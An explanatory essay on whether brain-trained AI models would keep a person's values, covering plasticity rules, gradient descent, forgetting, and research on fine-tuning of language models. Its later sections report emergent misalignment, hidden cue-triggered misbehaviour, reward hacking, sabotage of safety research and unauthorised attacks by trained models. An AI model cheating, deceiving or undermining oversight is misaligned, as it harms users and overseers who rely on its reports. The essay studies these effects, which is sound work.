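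In Byrnes's example, a language model could imitate Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Byrnes doubts that it could imitate the way Joe learns, at least well enough to spend years building up a field absent from the training data. For values, the worry would be that a model could imitate Joe at 30, and perhaps at 31, but could not learn from experience as he would and so develop the values he would hold at 50.

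One critic replied that imitation can select the learning algorithm itself. The developers define a family of algorithms with adjustable settings, run a candidate whose weights change as it learns, and adjust the settings until its behaviour matches the person's. The chosen algorithm then keeps running, so the model continues to learn. The two learners above are a small example. Their family has one setting, α, and five trials without reward are enough to choose between 0.05 and 0.5. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if the family includes the person's way of learning, but he doubts that anyone could search a big enough family. He says that even fairly ambitious searches over learning algorithms cover something like 100 bits of choices, which is tiny compared with the information in the source code of one such algorithm.

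Other critics pointed to recurrent networks, which carry forward an internal state that can store what the network has learned even when its weights are frozen. In meta-reinforcement learning, researchers train a recurrent network on many related tasks until it can adapt to a new one through its activity alone. In an informal test prompted by Byrnes's argument, a programmer trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among options with unknown payouts. With its weights frozen, the network kept learning successfully up to the hundredth choice, although the training runs had lasted only 50. This is a counterexample to the claim that imitation can never produce a learner, but an easy one, because the strategy only has to keep a count and an average for each option.

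Byrnes grants that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle imitate a billion changing weights. He thinks training would never find such a solution in practice, and that running it would take an enormous amount of computation. He also says published work on the subject tends to confuse learning a skill from a teacher with learning how to learn. Someone might watch a friend take an hour and 20 attempts to beat a video game boss, then beat it themselves on their second try. They have learned the boss's weaknesses but have not become better at learning. To test whether a student has learned how to learn, Byrnes suggests ending the training data before the teacher has finished improving, then checking whether the student goes on to surpass anything it was shown. One critic cited a published graph as evidence of a student doing this, but later conceded that he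 had misread it.

Researchers could test a brain model in a similar way. They could record a mouse for four months while it learned a series of tasks, then train the model on the first three months of recordings. They could then give the model the mouse's experience from the fourth month and check whether the model learned what the mouse did.

So Byrnes's claim is too strong if it covers every kind of imitation learning. It is more plausible for a network that is trained only to predict the next moment and then frozen, since nobody has shown such a network learning for years as a person does. A recurrent brain model would have one advantage over a transformer, because it already passes a rich state from step to step, but that state might be too small. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, so if the state had one number per neuron, each number would have to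 track changes in about 2,000 synapses. This is a reason for doubt but not a proof, because many of those synapses may rarely change.

Neither reply solves the problem of the market stall. Even if a network learns how to learn, recordings in which sweets and praise always came together don't determine how it will respond when one comes without the other.

### Learning rules inferred from real animals

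Neuroscientists already use recordings to select among learning rules. In *A framework for studying synaptic plasticity with neural spike train data*, Linderman, Stock and Adams (2014) modeled the connections between neurons as changing under a rule with adjustable parameters. They examined whether recorded spikes could distinguish versions of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the relative timing of two neurons' firing determines how their connection changes.

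In *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* (2020), Ashwood, Roy and colleagues worked from behaviour instead. Their method splits the trial-to-trial changes in an animal's strategy into learning and noise, and estimates separate learning rates for different parts of the strategy. After it recovered the correct settings from simulated choices, they applied it to two sets of animal data. But researchers have to specify the form of each candidate rule beforehand, and an animal may use one that nobody has thought of.

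More flexible methods represent the rule with a general function. In *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* (2024), Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues modeled the change in each connection as a function of the incoming activity x, the receiving neuron's activity y, the connection's present strength w and a reward signal r. The program starts with a guess at this function and uses it to update a simulated network's connections over the whole experiment. It then compares the network's output with the data and improves the guess by gradient descent.

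In simulations, where the true rule was known, the method worked well with recordings that covered only half of the neurons. It had difficulty finding the right terms when the recordings were both very incomplete and noisy. The team also tried to recover rules from only a simulated animal's decisions to accept or reject a stimulus. The table gives the results for the version that used a small neural network as the flexible function. An R² of 1 would mean the model reproduced the changes in connection strength exactly.

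| True rule for the change in w | R² for connection strengths | Behaviour explained |
|---|---|---|
| x·r | 0.85 | 65% |
| x·r² − 0.05y | 0.97 | 35% |
| x·r − 0.05w | 0.87 | 57% |
| x·r² − 0.05x·w·r | 0.85 | 53% |
| x·y·w·r − 0.05r | 0.27 | 80% |

The model explained behaviour best under the last rule, where it did worst at recovering the changes in the connections. For the first rule, with a different flexible function, lengthening the simulation from 240 steps to 1,920 raised the share of behaviour explained from 62% to 80% but lowered R² for the connection strengths from 0.78 to 0.64. Mehta and colleagues suspect overfitting, and the figures average only three runs, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. Still, they show that a model can get better at predicting what an animal will do while getting worse at tracking how it learns, and a developer who checked only the predictions wouldn't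 notice.

The team calls this problem "sloppiness", meaning that the data leave some of the model's parameters poorly determined. If x only ever takes the values 0 and 1, for example, no data can distinguish a rule that uses x from one that uses x², because the two are equal at both values. A model could fit the data perfectly with the wrong rule and then fail when x reached 2. Infinite data would make the fitted rule unique, as the researchers suggest, only if the data covered the full range of conditions, since more zeros and ones would never separate x from x². Brains may present many such ambiguities. *Memories by a thousand rules* (2024) describes thousands of combinations of plasticity rules that can support learning and memory in large simulated networks of spiking neurons.

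Mehta and colleagues then studied 18 real fruit flies that chose between two odours in a Y-shaped arena. Each odour's probability of bringing a reward changed between blocks of 80 trials. Adding a term for the connection's present strength to the learning rule clearly improved the fit. The term was negative, which means learned associations fade unless something renews them. An earlier method applied to the same task couldn't have found this because it only considered rules without such a term. A model without the fading could match a fly's preferences on the day of the experiment but then retain them far too long.

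*Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (Liu, Geadah and Pillow, 2025) presents the newest of these methods and applies it to mice learning the wheel-turning task from scratch. The researchers described each mouse's strategy with two weights, one for how strongly the picture affects its choice and one for any bias towards a side. The update rule was a neural network that calculated the change in the weights on each trial from the current weights, the picture, the choice and the reward. A recurrent version could also take account of earlier trials. The researchers fitted the rule to some mice and tested it on others.

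Liu and colleagues scored each model by log-likelihood, where a number closer to zero means better predictions. A textbook reward-learning rule called REINFORCE scored −60,576. The flexible rule scored −60,360 and the recurrent version −59,892, a statistically clear but small improvement of about 1.1% on REINFORCE. TinyRNN, a very small recurrent network from Ji-An and colleagues that predicts choices directly and has no explicit update rule, scored −60,564, almost the same as REINFORCE, even though Liu and colleagues had enlarged it. An explicit update rule gave better predictions here, but tinyRNN was designed for simpler tasks, so this result can't be generalized to all models that learn through their activity.

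The inferred rule was also less sensible than one a designer would choose. After a wrong choice, the mice's weights tended to change in a way that made them less accurate, although the error could have taught them something useful. The weights also changed more after a run of rewards. When the researchers repeated the fit from different random starting points, the details of the rule varied modestly but these features remained. An engineer who gave a mouse model a standard reward-learning rule would therefore get a model that learned better from its mistakes than the mouse did. A model meant to keep a particular person's values can also diverge from them by learning better than that person would.

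Liu and colleagues had to pool data from many mice because one animal's choices don't constrain the rule enough. Their rule describes a typical mouse, stays the same throughout training and contains no randomness. Pooling might matter less for a human model if the 2026 assessment is right that most differences between people lie in their brains' wiring and not in their update rules. Researchers could then work out the rules once and reuse them. But people do differ in how they respond to the same reward. For example, a minority of Parkinson's patients take up gambling.

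A larger gap is that researchers supplied the reward in the fly and mouse experiments. They decided which choices counted as correct and entered that into the model as r. They were studying how the animals used a known reward, which is the problem of the two learning rates, so Ana and Ben's problem never arose. *Inferring single-animal learning objectives in mice decision-making* (Geadah and Pillow, 2025) comes closer to that problem by trying to infer what an individual mouse is learning to achieve. Nobody has a record of which moments in a person's ordinary week their brain registered as rewarding.

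Even a complete and correct rule for how human synapses change couldn't be applied directly to a recording-trained model, because the model has no synapses. Mehta and colleagues tested their method with a model that had the same architecture as the network that produced the data, and they warn that a mismatch could lead to the wrong rule. A recording-trained model is mismatched from the start, because its weights don't correspond to particular connections in the brain. Its developers could rebuild it with parts that correspond to those connections, which would take it a long way towards structural emulation. Otherwise they would need another rule for changing its weights, and would have to show that this rule changes the model's behaviour as experience would change the person's.

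## How does gradient descent differ from the brain's own learning?

Gradient descent is the obvious rule for changing the model's weights, because the developers already used it to train the model. It changes a weight whenever that would reduce an error the developers have chosen to measure. Many of the brain's synapses seem to change only when something turns out better or worse than expected. The same event could therefore change a person but not the model, or the reverse.

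For a single weight w, gradient descent makes this change:

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

Gradient descent changes each weight w in a network by Δw = −η ∂L/∂w. The loss L measures how far the network's output is from a target. The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would rise if w rose slightly, so the minus sign means that w changes in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η scales the size of the change. In a network with many layers, backpropagation computes this derivative for every weight, starting from the error at the output and working backwards.

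Neuroscientists often describe learning in the brain with a three-factor rule:

Δw = η · e · δ

Here w is the strength of a synapse, and e is its eligibility trace, a temporary mark left by recent activity. The trace grows when the sending neuron is active (x) while the receiving neuron is excited (y), and then fades:

de/dt = f(x) · g(y) − e/τ

The functions f and g convert the two neurons' activity into numbers, and τ sets how long the trace lasts. The third factor, δ, is a signal that reaches many synapses at once. Modellers usually take it to be reward minus expected reward, the same prediction error as in the café. A positive δ strengthens the marked synapses and a negative δ weakens them. If δ is zero, they don't change, however active they have been.

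The trace is needed because rewards come after the actions that earn them. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a baby who grabs at her bottle and gets it on the third try. Suppose the tries are a second apart and the milk comes right after the last one. If τ is one second, the traces of the first and second tries have faded to 14% and 37% by then, so the successful movement gets most of the credit. If τ is ten seconds, those traces are still at 82% and 90%, and the baby learns the failed movements almost as well as the successful one. Theorists therefore expected traces for simple actions to last between about 0.2 and 2 seconds.

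### How well established is the three-factor rule?

Direct evidence for such traces came decades after the theory. In one experiment that Gerstner and colleagues review, Yagishita and colleagues studied single synapses in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry. They activated a synapse, made the receiving neuron fire immediately after, and then used light to make nearby fibres release dopamine. The synapse grew if the dopamine came during the pairing or up to a second after it ended, but not if it came four seconds after.

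Other regions use other chemicals and time limits. In slices of cortex, He and colleagues found that noradrenaline could strengthen a synapse up to five seconds after one kind of pairing, and that serotonin could weaken it up to 2.5 seconds after another. Dopamine had no effect in visual cortex. In the hippocampus, which is important for memory, dopamine still had an effect after a minute. Even in the striatum, where the evidence for the rule is strongest, cells that promote an action respond to dopamine differently from cells that suppress one, according to *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*.

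Some findings don't fit the rule. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* reports that one form of learning in the hippocampus is inconsistent with any three-factor rule that requires both neurons to be active together. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, tracked synapses in mice and found two rules in the same neuron. Synapses on the neuron's upper branches strengthened when their neighbours were active, while those on its lower branches strengthened when the neuron itself fired. Blocking the neuron's firing reduced only the change on the lower branches. The findings surprised the researchers, according to UC San Diego Today's *Groundbreaking study uncovers how our brain learns*.

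The claim that nothing changes when δ is zero is partly a modelling assumption. *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities* assumes no significant change in striatal synapses at ordinary dopamine levels, but simpler rules, in which neurons that fire together strengthen their connection, need no third signal. Recordings of dopamine neurons don't settle the matter either. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* points out that measuring a prediction-error signal doesn't show that it causes learning. There is good evidence that some synapses change only after a signal about the outcome, but much less evidence that one formula describes learning across the brain.

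### A network with two weights

A very small network is enough to show how the rules differ. Suppose a model's willingness to help someone is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is 1 if someone asks for help and x₂ is 1 if that person is a friend. In the recordings only friends ever asked, and the person always helped, so the model has seen only x = (1, 1) with y = 1. As with the sweets and the praise at the market stall, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero ends at (0.5, 0.5), because the two inputs always came together and so both weights received the same changes.

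The developers now want the model to help strangers as readily as friends. They train it on x = (1, 0) with a target of 1, using the loss L = ½(y − 1)². The derivative is (y − 1)x₁ for the first weight and (y − 1)x₂ for the second. Since y starts at 0.5, the derivatives start at −0.5 and 0. With η = 0.5, w₁ rises to 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1, while w₂ doesn't change. The model now helps strangers as intended, but its response to friends has also risen from 1 to 1.5. The developers didn't intend this increase, and the loss doesn't measure it because the new data includes no friends.

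Suppose the stranger's request turns out as well as expected. Under the three-factor rule, the synapse behind w₁ acquires a trace, but δ is 0, so both weights stay at 0.5 and the response to friends stays at 1.

The three-factor rule doesn't protect old behaviour in general, though. If helping the stranger had been unexpectedly pleasant, w₁ would have risen, and the response to friends would have risen too. Under both rules, a change made for strangers spreads to friends through the weight they share. Gradient descent makes that change when the output doesn't match the developers' target, while the three-factor rule makes it when the reward differs from what was expected.

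The result of further training also depends on which of the perfectly fitting weights the model started with:

| Starting weights | Response to friends before | Response to friends after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (3, −2) | 1 | −1 |

All four models end up treating strangers as the developers wanted, but one becomes actively unhelpful to its friends. A large network has more capacity to handle friends and strangers separately, but if the new data contain only strangers, the loss doesn't require it to.

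### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when new training largely destroys what a network could do before. As in the small example, the old and new tasks share weights and the loss measures only the new task, so gradient descent will make changes that slightly improve the new task no matter how much they harm the old one. Developers can limit the damage, for example by mixing old examples into the new training, but they have to know which old behaviour to include.

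It is easier to notice when a model has lost a skill than when it has lost a value. Somebody will notice that a model has lost its French the next time it has to speak the language, but a lost reluctance to betray confidences may not show for months, until the model has something to gain by betraying one.

People forget too, and a faithful model should forget roughly what its original would. But people rarely lose an old ability because they have practised a new one. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, think this is because the brain learns in a different order. In backpropagation, the weights change first, and the network's activity changes as a result. They propose that in the brain, activity first settles into a pattern that would have produced the right answer, and the synapses then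 change to make that pattern easier to produce, a process they call prospective configuration.

In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell. In a network where both expectations depend on a shared hidden neuron, backpropagation weakens the path from the river to that neuron, so the expectation of the smell weakens too.

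Suppose the river drives one hidden neuron h, h drives the expectations of both sound and smell, and all three connections are set to 1. The sound should now be 0 and the smell 1. One step of backpropagation with a learning rate of 0.2 lowers the river and sound connections to 0.8 and leaves the smell connection at 1. The next time the bear sees the river, h is 0.8, the expected sound is 0.64 and the expected smell is 0.8.

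In prospective configuration, h first moves to the value that makes the squared errors across the whole network as small as possible:

½(h − 1)² + ½(0 − h)² + ½(1 − h)²

The minimum is at h = 2/3. At that level the smell would be too weak, and this newly exposed error strengthens the smell connection while the other two connections weaken. With a learning rate of 0.5, chosen so that the sound falls by about as much as before, the results compare like this:

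| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 |
| Target | 0 | 1 |
| After one step of backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one step of prospective configuration | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Backpropagation would repair the smell over further steps, but the bear may need to find food before then.

Song and colleagues tested the idea in simulated predictive coding networks, in which activity settles in this way. In one test, networks learned to sort pictures of clothing from the standard FashionMNIST dataset, alternating between two tasks of five categories each. Networks using prospective configuration forgot less of the task they had left than networks using backpropagation, and relearned it faster when they returned. In another test, the researchers regularly shuffled the meanings of some outputs, so the network had to revise part of its knowledge and keep the rest. Prospective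 configuration's advantage was especially large in this test.

In the shuffling test, the researchers started both learning methods from the same network, already trained with backpropagation. A predictive coding network makes the same predictions as an ordinary layered network with corresponding weights. So developers might be able to train a brain model by gradient descent and change its learning rule afterwards, although nobody has tried this and the settling phase takes a lot of computation.

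The evidence that brains learn this way is less direct. In one of the experiments Song and colleagues re-examined, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later the researchers combined the "blue" push with a red background. Participants then adjusted how they moved on blue backgrounds, although they had just seen a red one, as if the push had brought the blue situation to mind. In another experiment, people chose between two options, one of which paid better, and the better option occasionally switched. Brain scans suggested that after an unrewarded choice, people valued the option they had picked less and the other option more. Small networks using prospective configuration reproduced both results, but the same networks trained by backpropagation did not.

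Other theories had already explained these results by assuming that people draw statistical inferences about a hidden situation, so the simulations show only that prospective configuration could produce such behaviour. It would not have helped the two-weight model, because Song and colleagues show that its advantage disappears in a network without hidden layers. The response to friends would still have risen to 1.5. They also expect that the brain has separate mechanisms to keep new memories from damaging old ones. If they are right, a brain model that keeps learning by backpropagation will tend to lose more of its earlier learning than the original brain would from the same lesson, even when the lesson is correct.

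### Four ways to continue training

Less interference helps a model keep its old values, but the training objective determines which values further learning strengthens. Suppose a model copies a conscientious doctor who spends a long time with frightened patients, and the model is now used in a busy clinic. Its developers could continue its training in at least four ways.

They could keep recording the doctor and train the model on each new month of data. Her brain's learning then determines which values grow stronger. If she loses a patient through haste and becomes more careful, the model learns her caution from the recordings, at least where it shows in her brain activity. But the model learns from her experiences, not its own. If the model makes a fatal mistake and she doesn't, training on the new recordings pulls it back towards a doctor who never made one. Her recordings can't show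 how she would have changed in the model's place, and there will be no new ones after she dies.

The clinic might prefer to reward the model for the number of patients it sees. A common way to do this, called policy gradient, changes each weight by

Δw = η · R · ∂ log p/∂w

where p is the probability the model gave to the action it took and R is the reward compared with the average. Actions that beat the average become more likely. The formula looks a lot like the three-factor rule, and the resemblance is no accident: *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* gives policy-gradient methods as one theoretical source of eligibility traces. But here the clinic's managers define R. Sitting with a frightened patient holds up the queue, so training wears the habit away, although no manager ever decided that patience was a fault. Values that make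 no difference to the score may survive, or they may shift because they share weights with something that does, an effect researchers have measured in existing AI models.

A reward can also come from brain signals, as in Donoso's proposal for "reinforcement learning from human brain". Donoso argues that people's ratings of AI answers capture only part of how they value things, and brain signals might add some of what is missing. The values a model learned this way would depend heavily on whose brain the developers used and how well they could read it.

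Another option is to train the model on its own output. If the target is exactly what the model already predicts, the error is zero and nothing changes. But a model usually picks its actions partly at random. Suppose the doctor's model gives bad news plainly 90% of the time and softens it otherwise, and after every ten conversations the developers retrain it to match the proportions in those ten. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten were plain, in which case the model never softens the news again. If the retraining continues long enough, the model ends up either always giving the news plainly (a 90% chance) or always softening it (10%). The outcome is random unless someone selects which conversations to train on, in which case that person decides it.

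Finally, developers could build a plasticity rule into the model so that it learns from each patient as it works. *Meta-SpikePropamine* describes an artificial network of spiking neurons in which local activity leaves an eligibility trace and an additional signal turns that trace into a change of weight. This brings the form of the model's learning closer to the brain's, but what the model learns to value still depends on the source of the additional signal. If the developers calculate it from the length of the queue, the model will again be learning from the managers' reward. For the model to develop as the doctor would, the signal would have to rise when a patient stops being afraid, and by about as much as the doctor's own signal does.

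### What if brains approximate gradient descent?

The two rules may be more alike than this contrast suggests. Gerstner and colleagues point out that backpropagation can be written as a three-factor rule in which each neuron receives its own error signal instead of the broadcast δ. So part of the disagreement is over whether the brain can deliver such individual signals.

Many neuroscientists long doubted that the brain learns by backpropagation. *Local processors* gives two standard reasons. Backpropagation needs feedback pathways that mirror the forward ones, and it has to carry errors across many layers. It also alternates between using the network and updating it, whereas a brain does both at once. These objections have partial answers. Simulated networks can learn reasonably well when errors travel back through fixed random connections. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical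 error neuron microcircuits* presents a model of cortex that learns continuously, and changing a single setting moves it from learning much like backpropagation to letting the target strongly reshape its activity. Song and colleagues also note that their networks match backpropagation if the weights change before the activity settles.

The best evidence from living animals is an experiment that Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues published in February 2026. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's brain to a display. To earn a sugary reward, the mouse had to make some of these neurons more active and keep the others quiet. The mice learned this within a week. Meanwhile, the researchers observed the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive input, and found that the two groups received opposite signals. When the researchers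 suppressed these signals, the mice failed to learn. A broadcast signal can't send opposite signals to two groups of neurons because, in Harnett's words, "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal".

The experiment makes it more likely that cortex uses something like error signals for individual neurons. It doesn't show that the brain computes a full gradient through many layers, and the experimenters had decided what each neuron should do in the task. Dopamine and similar signals may well work alongside the more precise ones.

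Even if the brain's algorithm were exactly gradient descent, a model using it could still end up with different values, because gradient descent reduces whatever loss it is given. The rule by which the customer learned to like the café is an example of gradient descent. If the loss is ½(r − V)², its derivative with respect to V is −(r − V), and gradient descent gives that rule, V ← V + α(r − V). The mathematics is the same for a brain and a machine, but the score r comes from innate circuits in the brain and from a developer in the machine.

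In the two-weight model, if the target is 0 instead of 1 but the algorithm, the starting weights of (0.5, 0.5) and the stranger asking for help stay the same, w₁ falls to 0. The model's willingness to help its friends then drops to 0.5 instead of rising to 1.5.

For some kinds of learning, a network and the brain could have the same objective. Song and colleagues treat the brain as correcting its predictions of what it is about to sense, and developers can train a network to do that too. Such a model could notice as quickly as Ana that the sweets had stopped, without minding as she does. The MIT mice already found sugar worth working for before the experiment, and the instructions to their neurons, however precise, served that preference.

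## What has further training done to the values of existing AI models?

Nobody can yet retrain a model of a whole human brain and see what happens to its values, but developers routinely do something similar with large language models. A language model first learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. Its developers then train it on other objectives, such as giving answers that raters prefer or writing code that passes tests. The doctor's model in the busy clinic would likewise be fitted to human data for a long period, then trained by gradient descent for a shorter one toward somebody else's goal.

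Language models are an imperfect comparison for the doctor's model. A language model learns from a huge number of writers, including liars and novelists who write villains, while the doctor's model would learn from one person. Chatbots also learn much of their good behaviour late in training, and it may not be as deeply ingrained as a person's values. Researchers mostly judge a language model's values by its answers to test questions, which can miss as much as a survey of guiding principles does in people.

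### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on new examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security hole. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that these answers included violence as a way to make quick money and arguments for wiping out humanity.

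Most of the answers were still harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that a 20% rate of harmful answers came from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 preregistered questions, the rate was 6%. A control model trained on secure code didn't show the effect, so the cause was the flawed code rather than extra training alone.

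Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, then gave other models unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, the large model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, whereas after training on insecure code it wrote that it would go after them with a gun.

Training on bad advice also has this effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) prepared sets of bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with matching sets of good advice. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on any of the bad sets, but not after training on any of the good ones. A version trained on bad advice about cars advised someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Training on errors that were hard to spot caused slightly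 more misalignment than training on absurd ones.

The OpenAI team repeated the experiment on a GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it changed about as much, so the bad advice did more than undo safety training. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores as the clinic's reward would, also produced the effect when the scores favoured wrong answers. Because a score carries much less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on something the models already contained.

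Models differ greatly in how much further training changes their values. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two became more misaligned both times, and both have more than 200 billion weights. When the models were trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 did, but some of the measured misalignment was just the behavior they had been trained on, since the test also asked about safety and harm.

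Domingues and colleagues were stricter about this. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and left out any test question on the subject of the training. Their score is the share of the possible worsening that actually happened:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of a bad behaviour before the training and r′ is the rate after it. The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, had an average score of 0.565. For a model that misbehaved 20% of the time before the training, that score would mean misbehaving about 65% of the time afterwards. Ministral-3-14B also became less capable, so some of the change may not be a change of values. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001, but the training method could adjust only some parts of its unusual architecture, so its values may not be more stable than those of the other models. Size didn't predict the scores of the eight models. This doesn't contradict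 the earlier finding about very large models, because the largest of the eight has 70 billion weights.

The overall rate of misaligned answers can also miss changes in specific behaviours. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that gave misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions at the same rate. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of eight specific behaviours, most often deception. A test of whether the doctor's model was still kind might therefore not detect that it had started to lie.

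### Why would bad code make a model malicious?

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into a large number of features, many of which represent something a person can recognise. From 2.1 million features, they picked out ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective, which they call the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. When they increased its activity in the ordinary GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they reduced it in the misaligned models, most of the malice went away. Some models that write out their reasoning described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona.

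On this account, GPT-4o had already learned to imitate nasty characters before it was trained on insecure code. Gradient descent then strengthened a character who would write such code, though it could have fit the new examples by teaching the model a narrow habit of writing flawed code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models. When they strengthened single features, the models gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that matched the features and found mostly stories about villains and domination.

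In the two-weight model, training meant to change the response to strangers also changed the response to friends, because both responses depended on w₁. A persona feature would be shared in the same way, but far more behaviour would depend on it.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that this explanation rests on "complicated, subjectively defined manipulations" of a model's internal activity, and questions whether the spread of misalignment is surprising, given how the original model represents the training data. Other researchers stress the bad intent that the examples imply, or the mechanics of training. Domingues and colleagues note that the evidence for each theory comes from different models and datasets, so nobody has been able to test the theories against each other. The experiments that raise and lower features show that a persona feature can cause misaligned answers,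 but not that fine-tuning causes misalignment only through such features.

### Can more training undo the change?

Sometimes a small amount of further training is enough to repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on harmless examples. After 200 examples, it stopped giving misaligned answers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), 40 examples of safe financial advice greatly reduced misaligned answers, but the safe advice was much longer than the earlier risky advice. After correcting for length, the researchers could misalign the repaired model again. They suggest that both the damage and the repair are brittle effects that depend on the form of the data.

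*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt. It covers models that researchers had misaligned and then retrained on helpful, harmless and honest answers. The retrained models could pass the standard tests, but certain cues in a prompt brought back the full range of bad behaviour. Retraining lowered the overall rate of bad behaviour but made what remained harder to find, because nobody could list the cues in advance. Similarly, retraining might make the doctor's model patient again in every interview, but the model might still rush people whenever the waiting room filled up.

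### Learning to cheat

Few developers would deliberately train a brain model on bad advice. They could more easily make the mistake of rewarding it for cheating. This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, means getting a high score without doing the job. The clinic's model would be doing this if it marked patients as seen after a minute each.

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with loopholes. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models learned to cheat, and then also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, which nobody had rewarded. When the researchers added a few words to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much but did not become broadly misaligned. This technique, called inoculation prompting, prevented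 most of the sabotage and harmful reasoning. If the technique works as reported, two models can take the same actions for the same rewards and end up with different values, depending on how the instructions present those actions.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it hints about ways to cheat and 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. Only the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, and inoculation prompting again prevented the change.

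They then tried to protect the model before any reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, applied the idea to related questions and stuck to it under argument. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 (higher is worse), compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. The documents had already raised the score on one of the tests, but a clear gap remained without that test. The model's stated opinion of cheating was therefore a bad guide to how learning to cheat would affect it. Similarly, asking the doctor's model how it felt about patience could give false reassurance about how further training would affect it.

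Results on reward hacking are mixed. Jose and Stastny mention another team that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but no broad misalignment.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up, also found a narrower change. The researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's own training environments, all known to be open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model carried out serious unauthorised attacks to get a better score, which the original model never did. But in tests without a clear grader or a reward for misbehaving, the trained model appeared well behaved, and the researchers saw no sign of self-preservation or of sabotaged research. Like the Parkinson's patients who took up gambling,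 it had gained one new goal while much of the rest of its values appeared intact. Such a change is easy to overlook because the model did well on ordinary tests of good behaviour.

### Training that left most behaviour alone

Further training doesn't always have such wide effects. In these experiments, training on good advice or secure code caused little or no broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on natural, human-produced data, and found broad misalignment only where the training had left the model slightly incoherent or the model was already slightly misaligned.

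Stopping training early can sometimes prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by the eighth of 40 steps, before it showed any significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping earlier would have preserved at least 90% of the skill with none of the measured harm. This never worked for medical advice, because misalignment appeared while the model was still learning the task. A model that keeps learning for years has no such stopping point, although its developers could pause training on each new task once the model had learned it.

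How a model learns also affects how much it loses. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, with supervised fine-tuning, in which it copies answers that someone else supplies. They taught a language model maths, chemistry or how to use software tools, and taught a robot-control model to pick up a can. When both methods had reached the same level on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had lost much less of their older abilities.

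The forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the answers it used to give. Suppose the doctor's model breaks bad news plainly 60% of the time, gently 20% of the time and evasively the other 20%, and the clinic wants to end the evasion. There are many ways to do it:

| | Plain | Gentle | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Closest solution | 75% | 25% | 0% |
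| Copying a colleague who is always gentle | 0% | 100% | 0% |

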